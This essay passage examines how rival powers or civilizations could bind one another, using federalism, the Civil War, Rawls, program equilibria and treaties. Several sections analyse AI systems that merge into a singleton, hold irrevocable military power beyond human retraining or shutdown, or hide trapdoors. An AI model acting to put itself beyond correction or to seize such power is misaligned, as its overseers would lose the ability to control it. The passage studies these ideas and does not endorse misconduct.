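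Deudney says the early American union was not a real state because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence. Yet the states had too little autonomy to form a states system. They could not make treaties, and they needed Congress's consent to keep regular troops or warships in peacetime. Federal laws applied directly to individuals, and the Supreme Court could hear disputes between states. In a review of Deudney's book, the personal website *The Long View* infers that the union differed only in degree from the Europe of the Congress of Vienna, where the great powers also kept a balance. The comparison has some merit, because North and South did bargain like rival powers. But Austria and Prussia had no common legislature, and neither needed the other's consent to raise an army.

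The union also had unusually favourable conditions. None of the former colonies could easily manage alone, an ocean separated them from the strongest European powers, and most of their political leaders shared a language and English legal traditions. Even so, the union's restraints did not extend beyond its borders, and they did little for the Native American peoples whose land its members wanted.

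### Why the balance broke

The states of the union could often settle conflicts of interest. In 1832 South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within its borders. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use force, Congress agreed to lower the tariff over about ten years, and South Carolina withdrew its declaration. Tariffs are easy to compromise on because both sides can accept a rate between the ones they want.

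Politicians tried to handle slavery in the same way. By the end of 1819 there were eleven free states and eleven slave states, each with two senators. Congress then admitted Maine as a free state and Missouri as a slave state, and drew a line across the western territories to separate free land from slave land. It often admitted new states in pairs, though not as a strict rule. Because the free states' larger population gave them a majority in the House of Representatives, the South relied on the Senate to block laws against slavery.

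By 1859, California, Minnesota and Oregon had joined as free states with no new slave states to match them, and free states outnumbered slave states eighteen to fifteen. Deudney notes that the admission of Minnesota and Oregon made the South's position seem irrecoverable unless it could expand into the Caribbean.

A border could not settle the dispute, because each side cared about what happened on the other's land. Abolitionists thought slavery was wrong in Georgia as well as in Massachusetts. Slaveholders demanded that the free states return people who escaped, and a federal law of 1850 required ordinary Northerners to help catch them. When Congress let the settlers of Kansas vote on slavery, armed men from both sides came to influence the result. A and B would have a similar problem, since a border would not stop A from wanting minds in B's galaxies, or B from objecting to how A treated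 the minds in its own.

In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any slave state. He had promised to keep slavery out of the territories, not to abolish it where it existed, but slaveholders did not expect a growing Northern majority to stop there. AEI's *Slavery, Equality, and the American Revolution* says that proslavery Democrats then "abandoned James Madison's Constitution". Seven states seceded before Lincoln took office, and war followed. The slaveholders' fear of what a stronger rival would do later resembles the motive for preventive war in Fearon's account.

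This conflict was about interests as well as values. Enslaved people were the largest form of wealth in the South, so slaveholders had an enormous financial interest in slavery. But if money had been all that mattered, they might have accepted compensation, and they came to defend slavery as a good way of life. Interests are much harder to trade when values are also at stake.

The division of arms, which was meant to protect liberty, helped the seceding states fight. The regular army had only about 16,000 men in early 1861, while the states had militias, officers and a tradition of organizing their own defence. Many of the militias, which Madison had imagined resisting a tyrannical federal government, fought instead to keep about four million people enslaved.

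Hobbes thought that sovereignty could not be divided, because when the parts of a mixed government disagree about something vital, only force can settle who has the final say. The American Civil War fits his argument, but the union had lasted more than seventy years before it, and Rome's republic lasted for centuries, so mixed government can clearly last a long time. His argument is more worrying for civilizations that need their arrangement to last millions of years and expect to disagree about vital matters throughout.

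The union also has a poor record on domination. It restrained the states and the federal government, but the same restraints protected the masters' uncontrolled power over their slaves. According to AEI's account, federalism also sheltered the antislavery movement in the North, but in the end a victorious federal army freed the slaves. Nicoletti (2020) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Transcendent Constitutionalism in the Civil War Era* that American jurists then feared the war had released a force that could destroy federalism and leave a single undivided sovereign.

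### The case for a common sovereign

If the parts of a negarchy can still go to war, perhaps only a stronger central power can end the danger. Wood considers a voluntary alternative, Immanuel Kant's proposal for a league of nations that any state could leave and in which none could coerce another. Even if every country joined and behaved perfectly, Wood thinks their citizens would still be unfree, because only each state's own politics would keep it from interfering with the others. A weak state would be like a slave whose master gives him great latitude.

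Wood's global state would command its members' combined armed forces, protect their equal rights, prevent extreme poverty and leave nearly everything else to them. Members could challenge its decisions through courts, protests and the press. He suggests that allies who already trust one another, such as the members of NATO, could begin by pooling their forces. Small neighbours would then want to join, partly because they would otherwise live beside a huge power they had no control over. Wood admits that this might temporarily increase domination, but it also means that some members would join under pressure.

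Wood answers the fear of tyranny by pointing to the American founding, which united independent states for a few common purposes. But the founders left militias under the states, whereas Wood wants members to hand over command of their forces, which weakens the comparison. The American government that emerged from the Civil War came closer to his proposal, and he concedes that the states lost much of their original autonomy.

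In the classic statement of the opposing fear, John Locke wrote that a person is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under that of 100,000 separate men. B might reasonably prefer living alongside A and C, which have to agree before they can crush it, to living under a global state that could crush it on one official's order. Wood would reply that the official's power would not be arbitrary, since B could contest the order in court. But if B had no forces left, a ruling in its favor would protect it only if the official chose to obey or his own soldiers made him.

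American history gives some support to both sides. *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States* finds that the government's military capacity has tended to endanger democracy there. It identifies two main exceptions, after the Civil War and during the civil rights movement, when federal force helped make the country more democratic.

### Who would run it

The historian Campbell Craig accepts that a world state could become tyrannical but thinks there is no safe substitute for one. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, he argues that nuclear war remains possible as long as any state outside the central authority's control has nuclear weapons. Deudney proposes powerful arms control institutions instead. He fears that a tyrannical world state could kill its own citizens with nobody to stop it. He also argues that a world government could be much weaker than an ordinary state, because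 it would have no foreign enemies to fight.

Craig replies with an example. In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed an international agency that would inspect every country and control atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan at the United Nations, wanted no great power to be able to veto the punishment of violators. America would keep its bombs until the inspections were in place. Stalin rejected the plan because he expected Americans to run the agency. The American military chiefs were just as suspicious of him, and thought that even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating was not enough.

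Craig concludes that states will not disarm under an agency too weak to catch every cheat, and will not accept a strong one that a rival controls. He asks whether the United States would give up its weapons to a body dominated by Russian and Chinese officials. His argument also applies to A, B and C, so a proposal for common inspections would mean little to B until B knew who would build and direct the inspectors.

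How strong the authority must be depends partly on the weapons. If one hidden missile can destroy a civilization, inspectors have to search everywhere. If defences are so good that a cheat would need thousands of missiles, a much weaker agency could be enough. Civilizations therefore need a common sovereign most when attack is easy, which is also when nobody could resist the sovereign if it turned against them.

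The veto raises a further difficulty if the members pool all their forces and each has one vote on using them. If any member can block action, an aggressor can prevent the others from stopping it, but if the others can act without a member's consent, they can also attack a member that is innocent. The table shows this choice for groups of different sizes.

| Members | Votes needed to act | Votes needed to block | Can a lone aggressor block action? | Can others attack an innocent member? |
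|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | No | Yes, if both others agree |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | No | Yes, if six others agree |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | No, unless it has one ally | Yes, if all nine others agree |

No voting rule solves both problems, because a force that can stop any one member against its will can also overpower that member. Adding members helps, since nine powers are harder to bring into a conspiracy than two. Madison made the same argument about factions, but three civilizations cannot benefit much from it. Their safety would have to come from rules about when the force could act and someone who applied those rules honestly.

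### What civilizations could copy

Published rules would be the easiest constitutional feature for A, B and C to adopt. They could agree on a map of their territories and on what counts as an attack, which would reduce the risk of a war by mistake. But when they disagreed about how a rule applied, each would judge its own case. C could decide disputes between A and B, but it would have its own interests, and each side might offer it territory for a favourable ruling.

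Rival civilizations could also try to make themselves depend on each other for supplies, as a Roman consul depended on the Senate for grain. A might agree to power its warships with a fuel that only B produced, so that B could stop an invasion by ending deliveries. This would work only if A could not make the fuel secretly. That is a lot to assume of a superintelligent civilization with thousands of galaxies, given that Caesar needed only one rich province to stop depending on the Senate for supplies.

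Distance makes a veto slower. A tribune could walk into the senate and interrupt it, whereas a civilization in Andromeda would need five million years to ask for our consent and hear the answer. Over such distances, joint decisions might work for permanent rules and very slow projects but not for emergencies.

Equal vetoes would also give more influence to a civilization that is content for nothing to happen. Suppose that nobody may settle an unclaimed galaxy unless all three civilizations agree. B wants most of the universe left untouched, so it gets what it wants by refusing every request, while A gets nothing. Montesquieu expected necessity to push the branches of a government into action, but nothing forces B to settle an empty galaxy. The three could reverse the rule and let anyone settle unless all objected, but A would then fill everything it could reach.

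The American senator John C. Calhoun, who defended slavery, thought that a constitution consists in the power to prevent action. He wanted each major interest to be able to veto laws that harmed it, which would have given slaveholders permanent protection. If A were already tormenting some of its minds, a veto for A would also protect that practice.

A common people would be the hardest thing to create. Madison's remedy for faction works best when the same person belongs to several groups, so that his opponents on one question are his allies on another. The American union was in most danger once slavery, the most important question, had divided it into two blocs. If some of A's inhabitants also loved untouched nature, and some of B's wanted more minds to exist, they might oppose a war between their governments. They would need to be able to disagree with their rulers and have some power over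 them. A civilization that ran on copies of a single mind would have no such internal divisions.

Each civilization could also have a mixed constitution. If A could go to war only with the consent of several independent systems, and each controlled something the fleets needed, one system could not launch an attack just by changing its mind. A would not need to share values or citizens with B. This arrangement would make B safer if the systems had different reasons to avoid war and B could check that they were independent.

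Whether A's constitution would make B freer depends on what counts as controlling power, and republicans disagree about that. Some think reliable public rules are enough, in which case A's constitution might control its power over B. Others think the people subject to a power must control it themselves. On their view, B would still be living by the permission of A's institutions, in which it had no vote.

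## Binding agreements between powers with different values

B has no vote in A's institutions, but it could still make a treaty with A. The treaty would face the commitment problem, because terms that suit A now may not suit it once it is stronger. The treaty could last if A had its own reasons to keep the terms even when it could win a war, or if some mechanism left A unable to break them.

### Reasons to keep a truce

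In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls describes a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. The negotiators draft it so that neither side gains by breaking it, but each remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls calls this a modus vivendi, a settlement that each party keeps only while the balance of forces makes it advantageous. He says a settlement has "stability for the right reasons" if each party accepts the terms on moral grounds and would keep them even if it became dominant.

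His example is the Reformation, when Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Toleration could last only as long as neither side could win. In France, the Edict of Nantes of 1598 granted Protestants toleration and let them keep garrisons in many towns. After defeating them in war, the crown took away their strongholds in 1629 but let them go on worshipping. From then on they depended on the king's will, until Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685.

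The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel thought Europe had already moved beyond a mere truce. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), he described it as a sort of republic, whose independent members kept in touch through resident ambassadors and constant negotiation. In his account, they shared an interest in order and liberty, and maintained the balance of power so that none could dictate to the rest. Vattel also held that a neighbour's growth alone gave no right to attack it, unless the neighbour had shown signs of injustice or ambition. A state that accepted this rule would give up some preventive wars it expected to gain from. But fourteen years after the book appeared, three members of this republic began to partition Poland.

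Richard Little, in *The Balance of Power in International Relations* (2007), distinguishes adversarial balances from associational ones. In an adversarial balance, each state tries to gain on its rivals, and a balance results only because the others do the same. In an associational balance, states cooperate to maintain a distribution of power they all find acceptable. Europe's great powers came close to this when Belgium rebelled against Dutch rule in 1830. They met in London instead of fighting over Belgium, the French king declined the Belgian throne on his son's behalf, and in 1839 the powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. The guarantee held until 1914, when Germany invaded Belgium to reach France quickly.

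Cooperation among strong powers does not always help weaker ones. In 1821 Austria, with the approval of Russia and Prussia, sent an army to overthrow a constitutional government in Naples.

Immanuel Kant ridiculed the idea that a balance could bring lasting peace. In a 1793 essay, he compared such a balance to a house, from a story he credited to Swift, balanced so perfectly that it collapsed when a sparrow landed on it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he called Vattel and other writers on international law "sorry comforters", because states quoted them to justify wars but had never given up a war on their advice. His criticism is a little unfair to associational balances, since Belgium's neutrality lasted 75 years. But A, B and C need an agreement that can withstand much larger shocks for much longer.

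Rawls thought toleration could become principled even among people with different ends. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which each group finds reasons in its own religion or philosophy to support the same political terms. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, while an atheist might support it because the state has no business judging religions. Similarly, A, B and C could disagree about what the universe is for, as long as they agreed on borders and a ban on aggression, and each had some reason in its own values to respect these terms when it could get away with violating them.

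It is hard to see why A would keep the treaty. Suppose A values each hundredth of the universe at 1, and could seize B's 30 hundredths with losses it values at 5. It will keep the treaty only if it values keeping its word at more than 25. If A only wants as many minds as possible, it places no value on keeping its word for its own sake, and the treaty is a modus vivendi however sincerely A signs it. If A cares a little about promises, it will keep the treaty only when little is at stake. B would be much safer with a partner that refused to weigh its promises against what it could gain by breaking them.

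One of Rawls's arguments for toleration may not help A and B. He thought that conscientious people often disagree because evidence is complicated, concepts are vague and people's experiences differ, and that those who recognize this will not want to force their views on others. This makes sense for beliefs that could be mistaken, but A and B might agree about every fact and argument and still want different things. Rawls thought a liberal society would have to hold in check doctrines that rejected its basic terms, so B would be relying on force again.

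He was more hopeful about the long run, because people who grow up under a modus vivendi may come to value it for its own sake, as many Europeans eventually did with religious toleration. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson suggests that bargaining among several powers also helps, because they tend to justify their claims by appealing to prosocial norms, so their agreements reflect their more ethical values. But both processes require values that can change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI systems could preserve almost any values for millions of years. They accept that institutions willing to pursue philosophy wherever it leads might all end up behaving similarly, but A, B and C could not safely count on that.

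Kant thought that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent, because good institutions would make their selfish aims check one another. Writers on AI have proposed mechanisms that might do the same for agents that share no values.

### Programs that read each other

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time and never meet again. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to keep a truce or raid the other. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

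| | B keeps the truce | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the truce** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A raids** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by raiding. The same is true of B, so both raid and get 1, although they could both have had 3.

The result can change if each player hands the decision to a program that reads the other program's source code before acting. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Moshe Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program raids and A gets at most 1, so A has no reason to switch.

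However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of such a program makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A and B would have to agree on every character in advance.

Two programs could instead simulate each other, but each simulation would contain another, and so on forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this with programs that look for a proof. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No defector can exploit it, and it can cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself.

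Two FairBots cooperate with each other rather than each waiting for the other and defecting. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why with Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both FairBots cooperate. If it is provable, each FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, which makes the claim true. The system can prove this conditional from the FairBots' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds such a proof and cooperates.

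Other pairs of programs are harder to predict. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that some institutions that can fully see each other's procedures cooperate when one would expect them to defect.

Adding C makes simulation harder. A program can avoid endless regress by cooperating outright with a small probability, such as 10%, and simulating its opponent otherwise. Two such programs generate a chain of about ten runs on average. With three players, each program has to simulate two others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calculates how fast the simulations multiply. At 10%, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so there are about 350 at the tenth level alone. FairBots don't have this problem, because the argument from Löb's theorem also works for three players.

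But even three FairBots would not solve the coalition problem. A program equilibrium guarantees only that no party gains by changing its program while the others keep theirs. A and C could both switch to programs that attack B, and B would still lose even though it could read those programs and see the attack coming.

Readable code does not make terms fair either, because it would enforce extortion as reliably as a fair treaty. Suppose A can commit first to a program that raids half the time if B's program always keeps the truce, and every time otherwise. B averages 1.5 by submitting and at most 1 by resisting, so it submits, and A averages 4.

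This works only if B knows that the code it reads controls A's fleets, that A has no other fleets, and that nobody can replace the program afterwards. A civilization in Andromeda would be reading our code 2.5 million years after we sent it. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, the more programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain.

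Current AI systems can read simple programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% when the names in the code were scrambled so that it had to rely on the logic alone. In a separate experiment, agents instructed to deceive their opponents did not do much better than those opponents. This is mildly encouraging, but all the agents used the same underlying model and wrote short Python programs. A rival superintelligence would be far more complicated, and its designers would have a strong incentive to hide a trapdoor in it.

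### Merging into a common successor

A new system may be easier to check than an existing one. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares two AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Companies that merge avoid this, but have to manage people whose interests differ from the company's. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third that maximizes a weighted average of their goals, and giving it everything they own. They would only have to verify the new system while they were building it.

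LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander. One superintelligence wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants thumbtacks, and both know that the paperclip maker would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The successor can then use each resource for whichever product that resource suits better.

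However, a successor that weights two goals 60–40 will not necessarily produce a 60–40 mix. Suppose A and B own 70 identical galaxies, and their successor gives a weight of 4/7 to A's goal of filling galaxies with minds and 3/7 to B's goal of leaving them untouched. Each filled galaxy adds 4/7 to the successor's total and each untouched one adds 3/7, so it fills all 70 and B gets nothing. A and B could avoid this by having the successor maximize the number of filled galaxies raised to the power 4/7, multiplied by the number of untouched ones raised to the power 3/7. The best outcome is then 40 filled and 30 untouched.

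Fixed weights also cause trouble when the parties have different beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations that might build one powerful AI together instead of racing. He looks for policies that can't be improved for one nation without becoming worse for the other, judged by each nation's own beliefs. He proves that under such a policy, the AI must give more and more weight to whichever nation better predicts what the AI observes.

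Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks there is a 90% chance that the next survey will find a certain kind of galaxy, while B thinks there is a 30% chance. If the survey finds one, the weights move to a ratio of 0.9 to 0.3, which gives A 75% and B 25%. If it doesn't, they move to 0.1 to 0.7, which gives A 12.5% and B 87.5%. Both would accept this arrangement because each expects, by its own estimate, to end up with about 69% on average. But after ten such results in A's favour, B would have less than 0.002% of the weight and almost no influence over the rest of history, even though it had agreed to the arrangement in advance.

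Each party also has to check that the other hands over everything. Each could transfer 1% of its resources at a time and stop if the other stops, so that neither could lose much if the other cheated. But this would not reveal a fleet that A had hidden from the start.

In Alexander's example, the weights come from each side's chance of winning a war. A merger on those terms solves one problem with a modus vivendi, because no separate power remains to break the agreement when the balance shifts. But it makes permanent whatever advantage the stronger side had at the time. The danger to C is more urgent, because the successor to A and B would have seven tenths of everything, and Alexander lists a completely unified front against third parties as one of the advantages of merging.

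Dai suggests that AIs might keep merging until a singleton remained. Minds that cannot merge could instead rewrite themselves to share one goal, with a trusted third party to check that they had done so. He notes that this might stop with two groups, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

A merger may also be incompatible with popular control. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that humans can shut down or change seemingly could not merge with one that they cannot. If B's inhabitants can vote to change their system's goals, they are better protected from their own government, but A cannot be sure that B will keep its side of a bargain.

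### A jointly built enforcer

A, B and C could keep their own goals and territories and build a separate system to enforce a treaty. As a possible solution to commitment problems, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties with serious disagreements could design AI systems that embody a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it.

The enforcer would have to keep the same goals for a very long time. Error-correcting codes could preserve the terms of the treaty almost perfectly, and copies kept in many places would survive local disasters. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no time to drift, and brief it on the case. Several copies could also vote. If each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a majority will go wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Voting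 does not protect against a flaw that all the copies share, and each civilization would worry that another had planted such a flaw.

Distance is less of a problem for an enforcer than for a veto. Every galaxy could have its own copy of the enforcer, so B would not have to wait five million years for an answer from a central one. The copies would have the same goals and a fixed procedure for settling differences when two of them met.

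Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that an institution of this kind could last for millions of years, though less sure that they have identified every way its values might drift. But they assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They also think it might have to stop others from building rival institutions or escaping into unclaimed space. A, B and C would have to decide whether to create an institution that powerful.

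### Binding a leading state

Davidson's essay applies the same idea to states on Earth. The proposal first appeared among his brief posts in *Tom Davidson's Shortform*. He expects American companies to build superintelligence and leave the United States so far ahead that it might produce 99% of the world's output. He argues that middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should first try to stay strong by securing access to the best AI in exchange for the chips and diplomatic support that America needs against China. He also considers kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if America cut off their access. If these measures fail, he wants American superintelligence to refuse to help crush the middle powers.

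He thinks America might lose little by agreeing. It could still grow as rich as it liked and protect itself, and would give up only the option of conquering countries it does not much want to conquer. In return, other countries would trade with it and have no reason to threaten its data centres. But the middle powers' freedom under such an agreement would depend on the kind of commitment America made.

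A government with a powerful AI system could promise never to attack. Other countries would have nothing to inspect, and the next president could break the promise, so they would be in the position of a slave with a kindly master. Training the system to refuse orders to attack would help only a little if the government could have it retrained. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a related strategy, the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with a superpower and hopes that it wins the race. For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. Even if it does all this, its ally still depends on its goodwill.

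America could instead try to make the refusal irrevocable. According to Forethought's essay, America would then have to be unable to attack even if it retrained the system, switched it off, built a stronger one, changed the law or sent its own army to destroy the data centres. That amounts to giving an AI permanent military and political power. Davidson adds that verifying this would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than checking a technical property of a program. Inspectors would have to judge whether the American government, with all its other AI systems, could ever overpower this one.

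If the design worked, Britain would no longer depend on America's will, because no American could order a successful attack. But both countries would depend on the AI. Its refusal to attack would be an external barrier to America, but would rest only on the AI's own disposition, like the master's good nature. That disposition might be far more reliable than any human being's character, but nobody could correct it if it were wrong. If the designers had defined crushing a country to include invasion but not blockade, the AI might keep its commitment perfectly while a blockade starved Britain.

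A design that the middle powers could inspect and contest would reduce this danger. Davidson urges them to demand transparency about the model specs (the documents that set out how an AI should behave) of AIs that the American government uses. They would also need a way to object. Suppose the system had to suspend any operation that an international court was reviewing, and the middle powers helped to choose the judges. If America began a blockade, Britain could bring a case, the blockade would stop during the hearing, and the court's ruling would guide the system in future. Britain would then share control of the power it was subject to.

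Inspectors would also have an easier job, because they would not have to predict the outcome of every possible civil war. If America needed two years of visible work to build a replacement system that ignored the court, annual inspections would give the others time to respond. But the court could make mistakes too, or delay an operation that America needed for its own defence. And if America could replace the system secretly, it could ignore the court's rulings, as Caesar ignored Metellus's veto.

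The other countries must also still be able to respond when they find a violation. Davidson warns that the middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait. He expects people to hand control to AI gradually, with no clear point at which this becomes irreversible, so America could claim to have bound itself long before it had. Even a perfect ban on attack would leave the middle powers dependent on American technology, so he also suggests training superintelligence to guarantee them equal access to frontier AI.

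### Who controls the enforcer

An enforcer that A, B and C built together would not belong to any single state, but it could still dominate them. How easily depends partly on its size. Suppose that each gives up the same fraction of its resources to create it, that the side with more resources wins any war, and that the enforcer fights alongside whoever is attacked.

| Enforcer's share | What A, B and C keep | Can it save B from A and C together? | Who could defeat it? |
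|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36%, 27%, 27% | No, only from either one alone | Any of the three |
| 30% | 28%, 21%, 21% | Yes | Any two together |
| 45% | 22%, 16.5%, 16.5% | Yes | Only all three together |
| 60% | 16%, 12%, 12% | Yes | Nobody |

An enforcer with 30% has the advantage that it can protect every member, while any two members can resist it. It is much like a fourth power committed by design to helping whoever is attacked. But it could still defeat any one member if the others stood aside. And if A had planted a trapdoor that gave it control of the enforcer, the two would have 58% and could conquer both B and C. The smaller enforcers are therefore only a partial safeguard against bad design.

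Such agreements also stop working if the balance of power shifts far enough. Suppose A's resources double and the enforcer still receives 30% of everything. The enforcer can still help B hold off A, but no longer A and C together. To protect B however small its share became, the enforcer would need more than half of all resources, and the members could then never overthrow it. But if one unit of defence offset a hundred units of attack, an enforcer with about 1% of all resources could protect even a tiny member and would be far too weak to conquer anyone.

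An enforcer with more than half of everything would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if it also ran the members' major affairs, but it could still have a constitution. Finnveden and colleagues similarly note that an institution could be strong enough to prevent any revolution while still letting people change it by voting. They think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

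The rules for amendment would then matter more to B than the enforcer's size. If two members could change the treaty, A and C could give themselves B's territory, and the enforcer would help them take it. If changes required unanimity, any member that profited from a mistake could block its correction for millions of years. The members could require unanimity to move a border and only a majority to correct the enforcer's procedures, but a majority might find a procedural change that had the same effect as moving a border. B would need an independent court to decide which kind of change an amendment made, and some assurance that the enforcer would obey the court.

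A's inhabitants would also need a say in the treaty. If it banned all interference across borders, it would shield A's rulers as a veto would, even if they were tormenting the minds they had created. The enforcer would then be enforcing terms that those minds had no part in writing.
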